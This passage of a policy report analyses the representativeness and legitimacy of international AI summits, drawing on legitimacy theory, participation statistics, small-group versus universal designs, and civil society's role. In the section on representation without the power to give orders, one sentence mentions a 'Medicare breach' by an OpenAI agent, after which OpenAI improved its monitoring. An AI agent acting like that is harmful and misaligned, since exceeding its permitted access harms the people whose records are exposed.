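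Kenya takes part in the summits, the UN, the African Union, the institute network and WAICO, and it has signed the Nordic call. It is the African government best placed to use one forum as leverage in another, but its clearest gains have come from the institute network, where it contributed work that other members needed. Lesotho has fewer forums to follow because it is outside the institute network and on neither the Bletchley nor the New Delhi list, but it also has much less to offer in any of them.

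Small states could reduce the burden by dividing the forums among themselves. One Caribbean government could follow the UN panel for its neighbours while another dealt with the summits, and both could report to the regional organisation, CARICOM. Regional bodies can already endorse summit statements, as the African Union Commission did in Paris. But members would have to trust another country's diplomat to speak for them, which is difficult on subjects where they have already made different choices, as ASEAN members have.

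## How representative the summits are and whether they are legitimate

A Caribbean government that lets a neighbour follow the summits on its behalf accepts that another country can speak for it. When summit hosts present a declaration as a global view, they need many more governments to accept that others can speak for them. The South Centre described the New Delhi summit as "an inclusive, democratic space" for cooperation, although roughly 75 UN members did not attend.

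### Three grounds of legitimacy

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two reasons people might accept an institution's decisions. They may have helped make the decisions, directly or through representatives (input legitimacy), or the decisions may solve their problems (output legitimacy). In 2013 the American political scientist Vivien Schmidt added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on whether the decision-making process is open, transparent and accountable. A summit could include every country but lack throughput legitimacy because the host wrote the text alone, or it could follow fair procedures and still achieve nothing.

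Good results can partly make up for narrow participation. Schmidt argued that good procedures can't make up for a lack of participation or results, but that secretive or biased procedures discredit both.

Scharpf and Schmidt wrote mainly about the EU, which makes binding law. In 2006, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a less demanding standard for global institutions. An institution should avoid serious injustice, provide benefits that states couldn't get without it, and follow its own stated aims and procedures. It should also have the continuing consent of democratic states and let outsiders challenge what it does. By this standard, a summit could be legitimate without inviting Barbados, as long as it achieved something.

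Velasco and colleagues define legitimacy more narrowly, as being recognised as fair, representative and authoritative, and leave out results. They therefore describe a choice between legitimacy and effectiveness. In Scharpf's terms, a small summit that made AI safer would gain legitimacy from its results but lose some from its limited participation.

How much legitimacy a summit needs also depends on what its host claims for it. Twenty-eight governments can state their own views without anyone's permission, but they need a better justification if they claim to speak for humanity.

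### Counting states and people

The 28 countries at Bletchley Park were about 15% of the UN's 193 members. The summit looks far more representative by population. These countries had about 4.9 billion people in 2023, or 61% of the world's population, according to UN estimates, and more than half of those people lived in India and China.

The 89 countries publicly named as endorsing the New Delhi declaration make up 46% of UN members and, on 2025 estimates, about 74% of the world's population. The number of countries had tripled since the first summit, but their share of the world's population rose by only 13 points because the two largest, India and China, had taken part from the start. Excluding those two, the countries' share of the remaining population rose from 39% to 60%, which better shows how much the series widened.

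About 118 countries reportedly attended the New Delhi summit, which would be 61% of UN members. There is no full public list of them, so their combined population is unknown. Participation was only slightly higher at the UN that month, when 121 members took part in the vote on the scientific panel. But the other 72 members all had the right to vote, whereas Pakistan had no right to attend the summit.

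Using population shares to measure representation also means assuming that a government speaks for everyone it rules. Myanmar's 55 million people count towards the New Delhi total, even though the army seized power there in 2021. An elected government may not speak for all its citizens either, especially on a subject that few voters have considered.

The summits look less representative in the regional figures. In this table, Europe includes Cyprus and the Caucasus, and Asia includes the Middle East and Türkiye.

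| Region | UN members | Countries at Bletchley Park | Named New Delhi endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 3 (6%) | 12 (22%) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 2 (6%) | 12 (36%) |
| Asia | 43 | 11 (26%) | 23 (53%) |
| Europe | 47 | 9 (19%) | 37 (79%) |
| Oceania | 14 | 1 (7%) | 3 (21%) |
| US and Canada | 2 | 2 (100%) | 2 (100%) |

Every region that could add countries did so, but Europe added the most. European countries made up 32% of those at Bletchley Park in England and 42% of those on the list from New Delhi, the first summit in the Global South. Africa's share rose only from 11% to 13%, though it has 28% of the UN's members.

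Part of this comes from how the EU appears on the lists. At Bletchley Park, only six EU members appeared by name, and the EU endorsed the declaration as a body. In New Delhi, all 27 members appeared separately. But that doesn't explain why 42 African countries are missing from the New Delhi list.

### Rank, drafting and expertise

A list of participating countries doesn't show whether each sent a president or an assistant minister. If the Indian government's figure of more than 20 heads of state is right, about one in six of the countries in New Delhi sent its leader. Velasco and colleagues warn that such differences in rank can cause tension and signal uneven commitment. They recommend clear expectations about whom countries send, like those of the G20, whose members normally send their leaders. This would make the summits easier to compare, but it would be hard on a small country whose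 prime minister can make only a few foreign trips a year.

Influence over drafting matters more than rank, but there is much less evidence about it. The only detailed records of how guests took part come from the EU, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the 12 African endorsers influenced the wording of the New Delhi declaration.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that leading countries dominate agenda and standard setting, while many developing countries lack meaningful engagement. It recommends consultation on equal terms, technical help, and decision procedures that others can trace and hold to account. The conference is based in China, and most of the report's contributors are from Chinese companies and institutes, so they are not a very balanced group either. The report's criticism is still fair when applied to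 the summits, since no host has published other governments' comments or explained which ones it accepted.

The summits roughly quadrupled in size between Bletchley Park and New Delhi, while the number of governments with a nominee on the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel stayed about the same. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated someone to the panel, compared with 30 countries for the previous edition.

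### Two counts beyond the summits

In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven major initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Only seven states, the members of the G7, were party to all of them. According to the UN report, 118 states were party to none. Chesterman (2026), who was the advisory body's principal researcher, gives that number as "fully a hundred" in *Architecture Without an Architect*.

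The number of countries that took part in none of the seven initiatives is much better evidence of exclusion than the number that were party to all seven, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, which no country outside the G7 could have joined. That count is out of date, though, because the New Delhi summit has since brought in countries such as Bhutan and the Gambia. It also doesn't measure how much influence the participating countries had.

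The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), produced by a group led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, covers 40 countries and tracks five forms of government engagement: the Bletchley declaration, the Seoul ministerial statement, two declarations on military AI, and the first meeting of the institute network. France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US took part in all five, while 15 countries took part in none.

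The result depends heavily on which items count. Without the two military declarations, Australia and Canada would join the six countries at the top. If only the two summit texts counted, 20 of the 40 countries would have a full score. Seven of the fifteen countries with a score of zero are EU members, and the EU had endorsed the Bletchley declaration.

The choice of countries matters even more. South Africa is the only African country in the index, and it had taken part in none of the five. The index therefore shows no African participation, even though Kenya, which it does not cover, had endorsed both summit texts and joined the institute network.

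In ten of the fifteen countries with no government engagement, including Colombia and South Africa, the index also lists at least one person outside government who signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Experts can therefore join the debate when their government doesn't, though they can't commit it to anything.

### The case for including more countries

Shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* set out the arguments for and against inclusion and concluded that policymakers were underestimating its value. Her arguments support including different countries for different reasons.

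One argument for wider participation is that rules made by the countries that lead in AI today will eventually need the cooperation of many others, because AI abilities spread as development gets cheaper. Adan gives the example of software for designing biological molecules, which needs relatively little compute. If a single country failed to stop the publication of a tool that helped people make biological weapons, every country would be at risk. This is a strong reason to include states that could soon build dangerous systems, such as India and the UAE, but a weaker reason to include Barbados.

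Adan also argues that countries that take part early are more likely to stay committed. Her examples are the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, which rich countries negotiated in the 1990s, and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. She suggests that both failed because outsiders distrusted them, but opposition within the negotiating countries also contributed. France abandoned the investment agreement in 1998 after campaigns by its own citizens and others, and the European Parliament rejected the anti-counterfeiting agreement in 2012 after protests across Europe. Both cases show that negotiating in secret can backfire, but they support consulting the public more than they support inviting more governments.

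A third argument for wider representation is local knowledge. Many countries have faced problems that are less common in developers' home countries, and some have experience from supplying and labelling data. Kenya, for example, worked on Swahili in the joint tests. But a summit could get much of this knowledge from researchers without giving their governments a say in the declaration.

The argument from fairness, which political theorists call the all-affected principle, is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. It applies most widely because AI affects nearly everyone, in Lesotho as well as India. The principle is hard to apply literally, since almost any large country's decisions affect people abroad. It is more persuasive where the effects are serious and the people affected have no other protection, as in a small country exposed to a foreign company's models.

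Adan also warned that excluding countries from the summits would give China an opening to build rival coalitions. WAICO's membership partly supports this, since it includes many countries missing from the summits. But Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya joined WAICO after attending the Bletchley Park summit, so an early invitation doesn't prevent a country from joining a rival coalition.

### The case for a small group

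Small groups can agree faster and can leave out governments whose consent isn't needed. Adding a hundred governments to talks between the US and China would slow them without bringing in many more frontier developers.

Adan notes that rules can also start in a small group and spread. The OECD and the G20 first discussed a global minimum tax for companies, and more than 130 countries later joined the plan. Many countries outside the EU have also copied its data protection law. Okolo and Raji are more critical of this kind of spread, citing concerns that European rules fit badly in countries with different social norms, economies and capacity to enforce the law.

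Chesterman points out that governments deliberately began human rights law with wide participation and shallow obligations. The New Delhi declaration has the same combination. But the human rights texts mattered because governments later turned them into treaties with monitoring bodies, and no one has planned to do the same with the summit declarations.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, combined the two approaches. Velasco and colleagues attribute its success partly to its narrow, clear scope. About two dozen countries signed it at first, and every country eventually joined. China and India held out until members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help poorer countries comply. The small group moved quickly but needed money to bring in the others, and a frontier AI agreement might also need such funding.

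A small group also has to include the two governments with authority over most frontier developers. The small leaders' session on testing at Bletchley Park left out one of them, China, which isn't a member of the G7 either. The G7 can give non-members some access by inviting them, and Brookings reports that its partner countries in 2026 included India, Kenya, South Korea and Brazil.

### How the two-track proposal compares

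Velasco and colleagues try to satisfy both sides by proposing a core track of 16 members and a wider track of guests. Adan is also listed as an author, though the paper states that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every recommendation.

The core track would have more control over developers than the Bletchley testing session did, because it includes both the US and China. The gain in speed is less certain. Sixteen members are easier to manage than 118, but most of the difficult disagreements would be between governments in the core. The Bletchley summit had almost twice as many participants as the core would, and it still agreed a declaration on its first day.

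Counting all 27 EU countries, the proposed core's members have about 49% of the world's population. But none are from Africa or Latin America and the Caribbean, where more than a quarter of the world's people live. As at Bletchley Park, India and China account for much of the population share, which makes the missing regions easy to overlook.

The small-group argument doesn't justify this gap, because control over developers can't explain the membership. Australia, Spain and the Netherlands are on the list without a leading frontier company, so adding Brazil and Kenya wouldn't break a rule that all the other members meet. Brazil could also plausibly meet the proposed criteria on talent and regulation.

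The plan would do little to improve compliance, because countries outside the core would have to accept rules they had no vote on. Kenya's evidence from the joint safety tests belongs in the core discussions on advanced AI, but Kenya would probably be a guest in the other track.

Giving the African Union a seat would make the summits more representative, and one extra member would hardly slow the talks. The G20 made the Union a permanent member in 2023, and the Union's Commission endorsed the Paris statement. The Union's 55 governments would still have to agree on what their delegate should say, which may be harder than getting the seat.

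Velasco and colleagues also recommend regular contact with the UN to increase the series' legitimacy. Reports to the UN would let excluded governments question the core group's decisions, but those governments still couldn't change a text before the core group had agreed on it.

### Did wider participation weaken the safety content?

Safety took up less of the declarations as the summits grew. The newcomers may have diluted it, because a text that every government must accept can contain only what the least willing will tolerate. Velasco and colleagues list watered-down results among the risks of universal participation. But the hosts' aims and American policy changed over the same period, and these changes may also explain the decline. The table adds two cases from outside the series that help to separate the explanations.

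| Meeting or appeal | Governments | US president | Main subjects | Frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Biden | Frontier safety | Central |
| Seoul, 2024 | 28 countries and the EU | Biden | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Central, with planned thresholds |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 to 61 endorsing countries | Trump | Public interest, work, innovation | Little |
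| New Delhi, 2026 | About 118 countries | Trump | Access and economic growth | Not mentioned |
| G7 summit in France, 2026 | 7, with partner countries | Trump | Child safety, supply chains, infrastructure | Not a main subject |
| Nordic call, 2026 | 20 countries at launch, later 32 | Trump (US did not sign) | Control of frontier AI | Central |

The Seoul summit shows that a wider agenda doesn't necessarily weaken a summit's work on safety. It added two subjects while keeping roughly the same participants, and it produced the most specific text on AI's dangers of any summit in the series. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) records that it also won safety commitments from companies, including the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI, even though China's government did not sign the declaration.

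The participants changed between Seoul and Paris, but so did the host and the US administration. French organisers had chosen their broader programme in 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, so his policy can't explain that choice. Velasco and colleagues observe that each summit's focus has largely followed the host's national priorities. India fits that pattern well, because its officials announced the move away from safety ten weeks before the New Delhi summit.

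The hosts' aims may also explain the size of the meetings. A government that wants to discuss development has good reason to invite developing countries, while one worried about frontier AI laboratories needs fewer guests. Large summits would then tend to have weak safety texts even if no guest had objected to any safety language.

American policy probably affected the wording more than the choice of subjects. The Biden administration had promoted safety institutes, but the Trump administration rejected the Paris statement. A host that wanted an American endorsement in 2026 had little reason to revive the Seoul thresholds. Chesterman writes that many attendees described the Paris meeting as closer to a trade show than a forum for managing AI.

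The G7 summit is evidence that smaller groups don't always reach stronger agreements. Its seven members could have agreed on frontier safety more easily than a hundred governments, but their AI discussions centred on child safety, supply chains, infrastructure and incident sharing. Brookings notes that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own scheme for reporting on advanced AI. The Nordic call was much stronger on frontier risk, and by November it had more than four times as many countries as the G7. But it attracted only governments that already agreed with it, so it doesn't show what a negotiation among all governments would produce.

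On this evidence, broader participation was at most a secondary cause of the decline in safety content. The hosts' aims best explain why the summits changed subject, and American policy may explain why so little safety language survived in New Delhi. Drafts showing that newcomers removed safety clauses would change that judgement. A summit with broad participation and a host that put frontier safety first would be a better test than any so far. The Bridgetown meeting came close, but it had no negotiated text that participants could have weakened.

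### Whether governments have the power to decide

In a review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, Chesterman doubts that more representative attendance would solve the main problem. He objects to how often Maas writes about what "we" should do. A few companies decide what frontier systems to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release them, so Kenya could attend every summit and still have no part in those decisions.

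UN agreements use different language for governments and companies. Chesterman notes that in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, governments committed to making their laws on digital technology comply with human rights but only "called on" companies to respect those rights. Signatories can use a declaration to state their own intentions, but not to direct companies that haven't signed it.

He does not claim that states are powerless, since they can regulate markets, tax companies and control supplies of chips. The US has restricted exports of advanced chips, and in January 2025 it adopted controls on the weights of some models. The next administration refused to enforce the rule containing those controls and moved to rescind it. By mid-2026 the US government was providing for voluntary checks on frontier models before release, but the benchmarking was classified. These checks may make other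 countries safer, but those countries can't see the results or complain if the tests miss something.

This part of his argument is hard to dispute. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 also showed that the US government can overrule a leading company within its jurisdiction. Most summit participants have no comparable power. Giving them more seats would increase the summits' input legitimacy without making developers more likely to obey.

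Representation can still be useful when the participants can't give orders. Governments with large markets can copy a summit's recommendations into law, as the EU partly did with its code of practice. Companies also care about their reputations and customers outside the US. OpenAI improved its monitoring after the Medicare breach, even though Australia still had no law that punished what OpenAI's agent had done. Such influence favours rich countries with large markets and well-known parliaments, so it does little for Lesotho.

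Chesterman thinks the best reason for inclusion may be practical, because a system that criminals or companies can avoid by moving elsewhere will eventually need to be global. He also argues that major changes to international institutions usually follow a crisis. If he is right, what summits decide now may matter less than which governments already know each other and have a draft ready when a serious accident happens.

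### Civil society at the summits

Others besides governments could represent the people AI affects, but *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that only state representatives endorsed the summits' final declarations. China's Global AI Governance Initiative goes further by treating states as the only proper participants in international cooperation on AI. This view has not deterred many governments, since about 100 states joined a related Chinese-led group on capacity-building.

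*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "participation paradox" in which hosts increasingly invite campaigners and researchers to speak but keep them out of the decisions. Few campaigners and researchers attended the Bletchley Park summit. For the Paris summit, the French organisers set up a steering committee and working groups that included people from outside government, but their influence varied and access to the main summit was restricted.

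India's summit was more open than the earlier ones. The organisers approved events run by others, included civil society sessions in the main programme and admitted the general public. Hickok and colleagues' organisations held a side event for more than 400 people. But the organisers barred civil society groups on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and company executives were present. The groups' place in the programme depended on the host, and they had no procedure for getting their views into the declaration.

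Hickok and colleagues criticise the New Delhi declaration for not addressing human rights. The Paris statement did refer to them, although campaigners had only limited influence at both summits. The host's preferences and the wish for an American endorsement could explain the omission in New Delhi at least as well as civil society's limited role.

Campaigners also complain that nobody tracks whether governments and companies keep their promises. The South Centre describes one partial exception. Companies that made the frontier commitments in New Delhi are expected to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima process. That reporting is voluntary and companies describe their own performance, so it would not satisfy campaigners who want independent checks. There is no similar reporting on the governments' promises.

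Civil society groups also have problems of representation. Voters don't choose them, and the groups that can afford to travel to four countries in three years may not be the ones closest to the people affected. Hickok and colleagues work for two organisations that would gain from a larger role. One of them, the Global Network Initiative, brings together companies as well as academics and human rights groups. Their criticism is persuasive mainly because it concerns procedure, and a group can deserve an answer to its comments even if it has no right to vote on the text.

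They expect participation from poorer countries to fall in Geneva unless someone deliberately works to prevent it. Travel money would help, but they argue it won't be enough. They want sessions where governments, companies and civil society work together, and a standard way to collect and use comments, with older internet governance meetings as models. The Swiss government could try collecting comments this way at little cost by publishing a draft declaration, inviting comments from anyone, and explaining afterwards which ones it accepted.
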